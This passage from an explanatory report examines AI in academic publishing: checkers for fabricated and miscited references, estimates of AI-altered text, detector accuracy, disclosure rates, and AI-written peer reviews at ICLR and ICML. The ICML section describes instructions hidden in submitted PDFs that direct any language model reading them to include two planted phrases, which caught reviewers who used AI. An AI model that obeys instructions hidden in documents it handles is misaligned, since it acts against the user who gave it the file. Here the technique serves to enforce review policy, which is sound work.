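The tools are still useful for deciding what to check by hand. In the example with 10,000 references, an editor would have to check about 128 entries to find nearly all the fabricated ones. Authors can use the tools even more easily, because they should already have the works they cite. Naser trained a classifier that uses only the text of the entry, without looking anything up. Given a hallucinated and a real reference from a language model not included in its training, it would rank the hallucinated one as more suspicious about 83% of the time. That could help decide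 which references to look up first, but not whether a work exists.

A checker would save more time if it also found the work the author meant to cite. The benchmark *CiteAnchor* (2026) tests whether a program can supply the correct reference or recognise that there is none to recover.

### Real works cited for the wrong claim

All of these checkers stop once they find the cited work, so every tool in the table will probably miss a miscitation, where the work exists but does not support the claim. AI-text detectors do not help either, because they analyze wording.

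Miscitations matter more as chatbots get better at finding real papers. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined the references that three AI models gave in answers to unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all the identifiers existed. Judging from titles and abstracts, one language model found that 10.6% of the cited works did not support the claims, and another found 15.9%. These estimates are uncertain because the two results differ and because the full text of a work might support a claim that its abstract does not mention.

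Detecting a miscitation takes more steps than looking up a title, because a program has to work out what the citing sentence claims, find the relevant passage in the cited work and decide whether that passage supports the claim. *RefVerifier* (2026) first finds each sentence with a citation, then uses a language model to classify the claim and to identify neighbouring sentences that rely on the same source. It also looks for cautious phrases such as "may indicate", because a cautious claim needs less support.

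*Understanding before verifying* (2026) adds a step in which the program restates the claim before searching for evidence. A sentence may combine several claims or include details that the cited work was never meant to support, so a program that compares the whole sentence with the source could wrongly report a miscitation.

Citation checks can have more than two results. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a set of 250 citations labeled fully substantiated, partially substantiated, unsubstantiated, or impossible to substantiate from the cited work.

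The clearest results come from law. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested language models on legal citations, some deliberately altered. The models caught most crude changes but did much worse when a citation named the right case and pointed to the wrong passage. On the hardest examples, recall was 36.5% to 60.6% for citations from court opinions and 51.5% to 82.7% for those from lawyers' briefs. Models with higher recall tended to raise more false alarms, and none combined high recall on the hard examples with few false alarms. Citations in scientific papers may be even harder to check because they usually omit the exact page, which legal citations often give.

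Cost is another obstacle, since a model has to read part of the cited work for every claim. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, 2026) trains a cheaper model to imitate a language model's reasoning about how papers cite one another, and sends only difficult cases to the language model. The system did better than earlier ones on three benchmarks. Tay notes that no existing method for finding unfaithful claims is foolproof. Software can currently suggest which citations an expert should read, but a publisher could not safely act on its results alone.

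### When fabricated works enter the databases

Reference checkers assume that a work listed in a database exists. This assumption is less reliable for Google Scholar, which creates entries from other papers' reference lists. For example, Xu and colleagues found a 2024 security paper that cites an article on detecting malicious changes to computer chips. A consistent group of researchers cites the article, and it has a Google Scholar entry, so a program that accepted any such entry would pass it. But the team could not find the article, and the volume and page numbers do not fit the journal. The team suspects it may be an internal document that outsiders cannot read.

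The minimum citation count that Zhao and colleagues set for such entries offers limited protection, because even a faulty entry can collect many citations. Google Scholar lists 220 works that cite "AugMix" under the wrong title that Xu and colleagues traced.

RefChecker requires a page devoted to the work, which is a better safeguard if the language model follows that rule. Crossref is also less likely to contain fabricated references, because a work normally gets a record there when a publisher registers it, not when somebody cites it. But Crossref alone would miss many real works, so checkers must also search the broader databases and the web, where fabricated references are more likely to appear.

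Some checkers can also repeat their own mistakes. Xu and colleagues' program stores the references it has verified and accepts them later without searching again. Shi and colleagues' system does the same for any entry that closely resembles a stored one. This saves time and money, but a fabricated reference that passes once may pass in every later paper that copies it.

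## How undisclosed AI text in papers is found

Investigators have to infer undisclosed AI use from a paper's wording, because no database records who wrote each sentence. A chatbot's remark to its user, left in the text by mistake, is near-proof. Changes in vocabulary across thousands of papers show that AI use is common, but not which papers it affected. AI-text detectors can score single papers, and one did very well on manuscripts from before ChatGPT, but a score doesn't show whether a model polished a paragraph or invented it.

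### Chatbot phrases left in the text

In early 2023 ChatGPT displayed a button labelled "Regenerate response" below its answers. Some authors copied the label along with the answer, and the label appeared in their published papers. HKUST Library's *Papers with Evidence of AI Writing* reproduces published examples, including one containing the phrase "our knowledge cutoff in September 2021".

Two public lists collect papers suspected of containing undisclosed AI text. The news site Retraction Watch keeps one, and Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, keeps the other, Academ-AI. In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) analysed the first 500 entries in Academ-AI. He had searched Google Scholar for typical chatbot phrases, added cases from Retraction Watch's list, and read each passage to exclude those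 where the context explained the wording.

In 55.2% of the entries, the chatbot referred to itself as "I" or "me", in 49.0% it mentioned the date of its last update, and in 31.8% it used an opening such as "Certainly, here is". One paper on lithium batteries began with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", and the journal retracted it. An article on a possible COVID-19 treatment includes the phrase "my last knowledge update in September 2023". Its journal published an erratum but left the chatbot's text in place. Another 6.8% of the entries have publication dates long before ChatGPT's release, probably because some publishers give false dates.

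Glynn also found that the affected journals had higher citation scores than others, and concludes that well-resourced journals are failing to catch obvious cases. These journals did miss some, but the comparison is weak evidence that they do worse than other journals. The 70 affected journals published a median of 363 documents in 2023, compared with 42 for the rest, so they had many more chances to appear on the list.

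These phrases leave little doubt that AI wrote a passage. But an author who rereads the text once will delete them, so the lists are almost useless for estimating how many authors use AI.

### Tortured phrases and the Problematic Paper Screener

Guillaume Cabanac, who found the false reference to his own preprint in a dentistry article, looks instead for bizarre substitutes for standard terms, such as "bosom peril" for breast cancer. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) described papers full of them. The phrases come from paraphrasing software, which replaces words with synonyms so that plagiarism checkers will not detect copied text. The software does not treat a technical term as a unit, so "random forest", a statistical method, becomes "arbitrary timberland". Someone who has read about breast cancer in English knows the standard term, and *From "Arbitrary Timberland"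 To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) points out that such phrases do not come from writing in a second language.

Tortured phrases are evidence of disguised copying, often by paper mills, more than of chatbot use. Chatbots usually leave technical terms intact when they paraphrase, so a search for tortured phrases will probably miss text copied with a chatbot's help.

The three researchers built the Problematic Paper Screener to search for these phrases. Cabanac writes in *Problematic Paper Screener* that the tool combs through 130 million publications every week. It searches Dimensions, a database that covers the full text of many papers, and can find a phrase even when other words separate its parts. It lists papers that contain at least five tortured phrases or a single unmistakable one, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". People then assess the listed papers and report problematic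 ones on PubPeer.

*The ‘Problematic Paper Screener’ automatically selects suspect publications* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) reported 1,694 papers with tortured phrases. By February 2025, more than 18,000 papers had at least five such phrases, and journals had retracted about 2,900 of them, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025). The Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* page says the listed papers are 3% of all those with at least one such phrase. At that ratio, 18,000 listed papers imply about 600,000 with at least one, many of them presumably innocent.

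The screener's other detectors, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* page names, mostly look for problems unrelated to chatbots:

- **SCIgen** and **Mathgen** find papers made with two older programs that fill templates with computer science or mathematical nonsense. In 2022 they had found 264 and 11 papers. A similar detector for a generator called SBIR had found 4.
- **Citejacked** finds papers that cite hijacked journals, which are fraudulent copies of real ones.
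- **Seek&Blastn** finds papers in which a DNA or RNA sequence does not match the gene that the authors say it targets.
- **Problematic Cell Lines** finds experiments on cells that other researchers have shown to be contaminated or misidentified.
- **Annulled** lists retracted papers, and **Concerning** lists those with an expression of concern.
- **Feet of Clay** finds papers that cite retracted work.

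People need to assess the search results because the search ignores context. A paper about tortured phrases has to quote them, so the screener may list it. Experts also have to find new phrases by reading suspicious papers. In *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024), the best automatic method found 87% of the tortured phrases in a test, but only 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured.

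### Counting words that suddenly became common

Even when chatbot text has no obvious trace of its origin, it overuses certain words. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined 15.1 million PubMed abstracts. For each word, they extended its trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. Nearly all the words that rose unexpectedly in 2024 were matters of style, and two-thirds were verbs, whereas those that rose during the pandemic were nearly all about the subject, such as "remdesivir".

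Common words are more useful than "delves" for estimating how many abstracts a language model has altered. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives "these" as an example. If the 2018 to 2022 trend had continued, 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would have contained the word, but 50% did. The simplest estimate is the difference, so a model altered at least 17% of the abstracts.

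That is too low, because a third of the altered abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Let *s* be the share of abstracts that a model altered, *e* the expected frequency of the word, and *m* its frequency in altered abstracts. The observed frequency *o* is then a mixture:

*o* = (1 − *s*) × *e* + *s* × *m*

Solving for *s* gives:

*s* = (*o* − *e*) / (*m* − *e*)

Nobody knows *m*, but it cannot exceed 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible share, (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%.

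Many altered abstracts do not contain the word "these", so researchers count abstracts with at least one word from a longer list. Kobak and colleagues used two separate lists and the simple difference, and estimated that models had altered at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues used the stronger formula and chose the list that gave the highest reliable result. They estimated 31% for 2024 and 68% for December 2025. For full papers, which count as altered if even one section is, they estimated 89% for December 2025.

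Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, had a language model produce versions of scientific text, then calculated which blend of human and machine word frequencies best matched each month's papers. In tests with known blends, the error stayed below 3.5 percentage points. The method's weakness is that its estimates depend on the prompts and the model. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two studies of this type gave estimates of 18% and 35% for the same computer science abstracts.

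Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched full texts in a wider range of subjects for pairs of words such as "additionally" and "pivotal". As a control he used "red", "blue" and "yellow", which chatbots are unlikely to overuse, and their frequency barely changed. In engineering, papers with such pairs were 3.7 times as common in 2024 as before ChatGPT, but only 1.3 times as common in philosophy, history and law. Authors in the humanities may be less willing to let a chatbot write for them, though their papers also tend to take longer to be published. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) found that the share of AI-affected abstracts in that field rose from 15.3% in 2024 to 26.9% in 2025.

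The effect also occurs in Korean. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) found that a verb meaning "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of Korean abstracts in 2026, four times the expected share.

| Source | Texts | Period | Estimated share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts on arXiv | September 2024 | 22.5% of sentences |
| Liang and colleagues | Mathematics abstracts on arXiv | September 2024 | 7.7% of sentences |
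| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% |
| Gray | Full articles in all fields | 2024 | About 12% |
| *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* | Abstracts in that field | 2025 | 26.9% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% |
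| Lee | Korean abstracts | January–August 2026 | At least 33% |

### How far to trust the 89%

Much of the variation in the table comes from differences in method. When Lee applied Holzwarth and colleagues' formula to the Korean abstracts of 2026, the estimate rose from 33% to 72%. Lee also ran the more cautious calculation on years before ChatGPT, when the correct estimate was zero, and it never gave more than 2.9%. The low estimates are therefore good evidence that something changed, though the high ones are rougher guesses at how much.

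The main risk for the high estimates is that they count changes in people's own vocabulary since 2022 as AI text. Authors who read AI-polished papers all day may start to write like them, and there is evidence that people now use words typical of ChatGPT in speech. Even a small change could greatly affect the estimates. For example, 95% of full papers from 2025 contained at least one word from one of Holzwarth and colleagues' lists. The formula gives an altered share of 68%, which implies that about 84% would have contained one without AI. If human writing alone had raised that figure to 90%, the altered share would be only 50%. The team tested the formula on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but the simulation kept human vocabulary constant.

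Authors can also lower the estimates by avoiding known marker words. Around March 2024, several studies named "delve" and similar words as signs of AI, and their use soon dropped or stopped growing, while less well-known markers kept rising. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that some markers declined in MDPI journals between 2024 and 2025. Newer models may also overuse different words.

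Surveys support the higher range. In a Wiley survey cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used language models for help with writing. Most biomedical papers from late 2025 probably contain some text that a model altered, but the method is not precise enough to distinguish 70% from 89%.

These figures don't show how the model was used, since a translated abstract and an invented one both raise the count. Lee offers tentative evidence for Korean. A prompt that asked models only to polish real abstracts could not reproduce the observed vocabulary, no matter how many authors were assumed to have used it, while drafting and heavier rewriting could. Other prompts might have given a different result.

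### How an AI-text detector judges a single paper

To train a detector, developers collect texts that people certainly wrote, usually from before ChatGPT, and have language models write similar ones. They give a program both sets, correctly labelled, and adjust it until it scores the machine texts near 1 and the human texts near 0. Then they choose a cut-off above which a text counts as AI-written. With a higher cut-off, the detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI text.

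A detection program trained on sample texts may be less accurate when authors use AI models or prompts that the samples don't cover. It also usually gives a score without reasons that an author could dispute.

Editing makes the score hard to interpret. If an author asks a chatbot to correct a paragraph's grammar, few words change and the score may stay low. If the author asks for better flow, the chatbot may rewrite every sentence, and the score can rise sharply even though all the ideas are the author's. Rewriting a chatbot's draft by hand can lower the score. Because the score reflects how much of the model's wording remains, it is a poor guide to whose ideas the text contains. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, which tested 18 detectors on peer reviews, treats fully AI-written reviews and AI-edited human ones as separate problems for this reason.

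The best recent evidence on false positives comes from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to its ten journals. Evanko and Di Natale presented the results in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* at a 2025 congress on peer review. The detector wrongly flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT came out (0.22%), and 0.07% of methods sections. In 2024, the detector flagged 23% of abstracts and 10% of methods sections.

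Nearly all the flags in 2024 were probably right. At the old error rate, about 26 of the 2,749 flagged abstracts would be false alarms, assuming people still write as they did in 2021. Reference checkers with similar error rates get a much larger share of their flags wrong because fabricated references are much rarer than AI-altered abstracts.

Earlier research found that detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers more often than native speakers. Evanko and Di Natale do not give separate error rates for the two groups, but their total of 40 false positives limits how large the problem can be. Even if all 40 came from non-native writers, and those writers wrote only half of the abstracts, their false positive rate would be 0.43%. That is reassuring for this detector and for formal scientific prose, but it does not show that the problem is small for other detectors or other kinds of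 text, such as student essays.

Non-native writers can be at a disadvantage even when the detector is right. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have AI text in their AACR manuscripts. Holzwarth and colleagues found a similar gap, which they estimated for 2025 at 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere. Many authors in those other countries presumably used a chatbot for translation or polishing, which most journals allow. An editor who treats a high score as a sign of misconduct will therefore suspect non-native writers more often.

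### How many authors disclose AI use

Authors disclose AI use far less often than these estimates suggest they use it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, Peking University, 2025) found 76 disclosures in about 75,000 papers. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. Even then, He and Bu estimate, there was only one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use.

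The true disclosure rate is probably somewhat higher, because the count included only disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, and some journals ask for the statement just before the references, in the cover letter or in the submission system.

He and Bu examined 5,114 journals, of which 3,556 required disclosure and only 27 banned AI writing. AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu take this as a sign that the policies have failed to restrain AI use, but most of the policies only ask authors to disclose it. The disclosures are more telling, because two-thirds of the papers that made one appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of all journals had one. On these numbers, a policy did not make disclosure noticeably more likely, although many of the policies may have been too new to have an effect.

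Asking each author directly appears to work better. Since 2023, the JAMA Network's journals have asked every author at submission whether they used AI. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts, rising from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. That is about ten times the rate in the published papers He and Bu studied, but far below the 23% of abstracts that the detector flagged at the AACR. The two groups of journals have different authors, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

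### Why authors stay silent

Some authors who don't disclose AI use are following the rules. Gray describes an emerging standard among publishers that exempts copyediting from disclosure, and each author decides what counts as copyediting. Disclosure rules can also be vague. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined 65 computer science conferences and found that 35 had a disclosure policy. Most of the 35 had borrowed theirs from one of four large societies, none of which specifies what details a disclosure should contain.

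He and Bu suggest that some authors don't disclose AI use because they fear stricter scrutiny or damage to their reputation. At the AACR, editors rejected manuscripts with AI text before review substantially more often than other manuscripts. The study does not show that the AI text was the reason, since weak manuscripts may contain more of it, but the result is unlikely to encourage authors to disclose.

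What authors disclose also suggests embarrassment. In one sample that Gray cites, about 80% of disclosures concerned proofreading and editing, and only 3.5% generating text. In the *Nature* survey of academics, by contrast, editing was only three and a half times as common as writing a first draft. The sudden decline of "delve" is harder to interpret, because some authors may have dropped the word to hide their use of AI and others because they decided it was bad style.

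In Bradford's article for The Scientist, *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Glynn compared silence about AI use to hiding a conflict of interest and called it a lie. He also wants journals to abolish exemptions for "light editing", because nobody can say where light editing ends. His criticism fits an author who had a chatbot draft the discussion section and ticked "no" on the disclosure form, but it is too harsh on someone who used AI to correct some grammar under a policy that exempts such corrections.

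### Whether polishing is as bad as an unchecked reference

A fabricated reference misleads readers however it got into the paper, because it offers evidence that does not exist. If an author uses AI to polish the text and checks every sentence, the paper's claims are still the author's own, and leaving the AI use undisclosed need not mislead anyone about the research. It is still wrong where the journal requires disclosure, because it withholds information that readers were entitled to.

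An author who does not reread text polished by a chatbot may publish a stronger claim than intended. For example, the author writes that night shifts may slow nurses' reactions, and the chatbot changes this to "night shifts slow nurses' reactions". Publishing the new version unread is the same kind of negligence as citing a work without looking it up, and it is harder for others to detect. Gray cites a finding that papers with AI marker words are retracted at perhaps twice the rate of others. This is only a correlation, but carelessness with both text and sources would help to explain it.

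Disclosure alone does not solve this problem, because a statement that ChatGPT improved the language does not show whether anyone checked the result. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) similarly argues that such rules cannot guarantee that a paper reflects its authors' judgment. If most papers contain AI-altered text, readers also learn little from a bare admission that AI was used. It would be more useful to state which sections a model drafted and who verified them.

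### Reviewers who decline AI-written papers

The *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (2026) is a public pledge by reviewers to decline invitations to review papers whose prose appears to be predominantly AI-generated. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and Auyon Siddiq, who studies operations and technology management at UCLA, maintain it. They argue that reviewers volunteer their time on the assumption that authors chose their claims deliberately and can defend them. Heavily AI-generated prose weakens that assumption, and with submissions rising, reviewers may prefer to spend their time elsewhere.

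The pledge acknowledges that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were. It sets no standard of proof and opposes accepting or rejecting papers based on AI prose alone. It also does not excuse reviewers who break their agreements by uploading confidential manuscripts to a detection service. In practice, many reviewers will have to rely on their own impression.

Reviewers will often have to judge whether a paper contains AI text from its abstract, since journals commonly send little else with an invitation. The abstract is a poor sample of the paper. The detector flagged AACR abstracts more than twice as often as methods sections, and authors who write the rest of a paper themselves may still have a chatbot tidy the abstract. A reviewer who relies on the abstract will decline to review papers by some of these authors, more of them from countries where English is a second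 language.

Refusing to review is much milder than rejecting a paper, because the editor can ask somebody else. But if many reviewers signed the pledge, papers with polished abstracts would wait longer for reviewers, and their authors would have a new reason to hide signs of AI use. Hullman and Siddiq want the pledge to push journals and conferences to establish, before sending a manuscript to reviewers, that its authors stand behind their text. They do not regard the pledge as a lasting solution.

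## Peer reviews written by AI

Some reviewers have AI write their reviews. A detector classified about a fifth of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. A reviewer who hides their use of AI may still have submitted a useful review, so the reviewer's honesty and the review's quality have to be judged on separate evidence.

The first large estimates date from 2024. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Liang and other researchers used word patterns in reviews from several computer science conferences to estimate that language models could have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text. In a later survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, more than half said they had used AI in peer review, according to the website AI Productivity. That figure does not distinguish between using AI to write a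 review and using it only to correct grammar.

### Pangram's count at ICLR 2026

ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews, so outsiders can analyse them. In November 2025, many authors suspected that they had received AI-generated reviews, and a researcher offered a reward to anyone who measured how common these were. Emi (2025) took up the offer for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector used, and reported the results in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*. The company scanned 75,800 reviews and 19,490 papers, according to daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*.

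Pangram analyzed the reviews with EditLens, a model that sorts texts into five categories: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, moderately AI-edited, heavily AI-edited and fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in over half.

As a control, Pangram ran EditLens on reviews from 2022. It wrongly classed about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated. Even if it wrongly classed 1 in 10,000 reviews as fully AI-generated, that would be about eight of the 75,800.

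The control reviews from 2022 predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show how often EditLens mistakes an AI-edited review for an AI-generated one, which is a much harder distinction to draw. Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that the detectors often labelled human reviews as AI-written after a model had polished them, as Kim and colleagues report. Some of the 21% therefore probably began as a reviewer's own notes.

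Authors relied on AI less heavily than reviewers did. In 61% of submissions, at most a tenth of the text looked AI-generated, while in 9% more than half did. About 1% of papers appeared to be entirely AI-generated, but ICLR had removed some such papers before Pangram scanned the submissions. Papers with more AI text received lower scores, perhaps because their authors had also taken less care over the research.

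Reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores. Emi argues that reviewers must have let the AI judge the papers, since polishing the wording would not change a score. The higher scores don't establish this, because reviewers who use AI may be less expert or more generous than others and might have given higher scores anyway. The direction of the effect is also unsettled. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that earlier analyses found AI-generated reviews to be harsher.

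The same post collects examples of careless use of AI. One reviewer complained about too much empty space in a paper, probably because the model could not read the figures. Another pasted in a chatbot's list of questions and its introductory remark. One promising paper was withdrawn after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram classed as entirely AI-generated.

### How ICLR responded

ICLR already required reviewers to disclose any AI use and held them responsible for what they posted. They could use a model to correct spelling and grammar, but having it write the whole review could violate the conference's code of ethics. Shortly after Pangram published its results, ICLR warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references could have their own papers desk-rejected. It planned to use detectors only to decide which reviews people should examine.

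In its retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR says it ran two detectors on all the reviews. It then told area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs were to treat a flag, much like extreme brevity, as one possible sign of low quality. ICLR will remove reviewers from its pool if chairs repeatedly report them for poor work. The retrospective does not give the number of reviewers penalized.

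ICLR did not want to punish people who had used a model for help with writing but whose judgments were sound. This approach protects reviewers from detector errors, but it also means that reviewers who submit competent AI-generated reviews without disclosing them will probably go unpunished.

### How ICML caught reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

ICML banned AI in reviewing in 2025. In a survey of its past reviewers that autumn, about 40% of the 74 who replied strongly preferred a total ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. Agarwal and colleagues, who chaired the 2026 conference, concluded that either policy alone would alienate many people, so they offered both a ban and a permissive policy of limited use.

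Authors could insist on the ban only if they were willing to follow it as reviewers. They insisted on it for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred limited use and the rest accepted either.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chairs then tried to catch reviews written by language models. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. Software searched the submitted reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

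The evidence is much stronger than a detector score because it doesn't depend on style. A reviewer has less than one chance in ten billion of being given a particular pair of phrases to avoid, and would hardly ever write both by accident. The chairs put the probability of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000 across all the reviews written under the ban.

ICML caught 506 reviewers who had used AI in 795 reviews. It deleted these reviews and removed 51 of the reviewers from its pool because more than half of their reviews contained phrases that indicated AI use. Authors had to nominate one of their own as a reviewer for each submission, and 398 of the 506 held this role. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers they represented, about 2% of all submissions, so co-authors who had done nothing wrong also lost their papers.

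The trap missed most offenders. It worked only if a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and copied the output without removing the phrases, and its existence was public for almost the whole review period. ICML caught fewer than one in twenty of the about 11,000 reviewers under the ban. In an anonymous survey after the conference, which excluded those caught, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model. Among those under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking for ideas for criticism or having the model draft part of the review.

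*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post, calls the use of hidden instructions to catch AI-written reviews absurd. It argues that reviewers turn to AI because conferences give them an impossible amount of work, and predicts that next year reviewers will simply check PDFs for hidden instructions. Atito, a critic quoted in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, likewise thinks reviewers get too much blame because they are the most visible part of a failing system. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replies that it identified hundreds of offenders and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it.

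The critics are probably right that the trap will not work for long, and several survey respondents already considered it obsolete. However, overwork is a weaker excuse here than it would be under a general ban, because ICML did not apply the ban to anyone who had strongly preferred the permissive policy.

### A randomised trial of the two rules

ICML also used the two policies for an experiment. Kim and colleagues took the papers whose authors allowed limited AI use, switched a random 10% to the ban, and compared them with the rest. The conference accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the others. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and reviewers' stated confidence was almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

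In a second comparison, individual reviewers were randomly assigned to a policy. Across the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, scores and confidence again hardly differed.

These results make it unlikely that the choice of policy affects many decisions, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of AI use itself. Pangram classed 48% of the reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% in the permissive group. The rule therefore changed AI use in only about one review in eight. If AI had raised the score of each of those reviews by half a point, the average would have risen by about 0.06, which is within the trial's margin of error. So the higher scores that Pangram found at ICLR could still be partly due to AI.

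### Do AI reviews find real problems?

One way to judge AI reviews would be to show editors pairs of reviews, one by a model and one by a human expert, and ask which they prefer. If editors mostly chose the AI reviews, this would show that they find them useful, but it would be weaker evidence that the criticisms were correct, because an editor cannot tell whether a plausible objection is true without checking it against the paper.

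Length can also influence judgments of review quality. At ICML, area chairs gave higher ratings to longer reviews, and in a NeurIPS experiment, evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. In the ICML trial, reviews of papers under the permissive policy were rated slightly higher, but the difference halved once Kim and colleagues allowed for length. It disappeared when they compared reviewers on the same paper.

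A more direct approach is to check each criticism against the paper. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol to compare the weaknesses listed by two versions of Claude Opus with the text of 30 papers. The text supported 87% of the points from Opus 4.6 and 83% of those from Opus 5.5, and contradicted 8% and 5%, respectively. Most of the criticisms thus had a basis in the paper, although the checker was itself a language model. But Opus 5.5 typically listed 27 weaknesses per paper after its reviews were converted to a standard form, so a 5% error rate means more than one false criticism in a typical review.

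Human reviewers also miss many errors. When researchers inserted a flaw into a paper at a machine-learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified it. In an early test on 13 short papers with inserted errors, GPT-4 found the error in seven. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) runs this kind of test on newer models, using astrophysics and machine-learning papers. It also counts false alarms on unaltered copies, which matters because a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every error.

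AI reviews can also contain fabricated references. Researchers reported some at ICLR 2026, and respondents to the ICML survey gave them as an example of inappropriate use. These individual reports do not show how common the problem is. An invented reference is especially unfair to authors when a reviewer cites it as evidence that their idea is not new, because they may spend days looking for a paper that does not exist.

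### Do they give the same score twice?

In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested whether AI reviewers give the same paper the same score each time. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that they had several models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

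Voss considers this a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, but ten identical scores is a demanding standard. A model with a 94.5% chance of giving its usual score on each run would give ten identical scores for only about 57% of papers. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

Human reviewers disagree far more. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) describes a NeurIPS experiment in which two groups reviewed the same papers. The results implied that only 43% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the process were repeated. The comparison is loose because the experiment involved different people, whereas the Auckland test had one model repeat its own work.

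Consistency is also no proof of good judgment, because a reviewer who gives every paper the same score is perfectly consistent but doesn't help the conference choose among them. In Guo's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of 24 papers a 2 on ICLR's scale from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance).

### Scores that depend on the model

Changing the model affects review scores much more than rerunning the same model. Guo had two versions of Claude Opus, released seven months apart, review 183 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2027. Opus 4.6 gave 62% of them a 3 or 4, the scores on the accept side, while Opus 5.5 gave 10% of them those scores. The newer version moved 95 papers from the accept side to the reject side and none the other way. The share of papers scored 3 or 4 also fell by 53 percentage points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

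Telling the models what share of papers to accept didn't correct their ratings. When the prompt said that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked for ratings to match, Opus 4.6 rated 92% of a smaller sample on the accept side and Opus 5.5 rated 12% there.

To find the cause, Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and had each version rate both sets of criticisms. Replacing the older version's criticisms with the newer version's lowered the accept share by 35 points. Most of this drop remained after a model rewrote all the criticisms in neutral language, so the newer version's harsher tone explains only part of it. The newer version also raised more problems.

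Models from different families also disagree. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. The most generous rated 99% of them "weak accept" or higher, and the strictest only 7%. ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of submissions. If reviewers privately ask different chatbots for a score, a paper's chances may depend on which chatbots they use.

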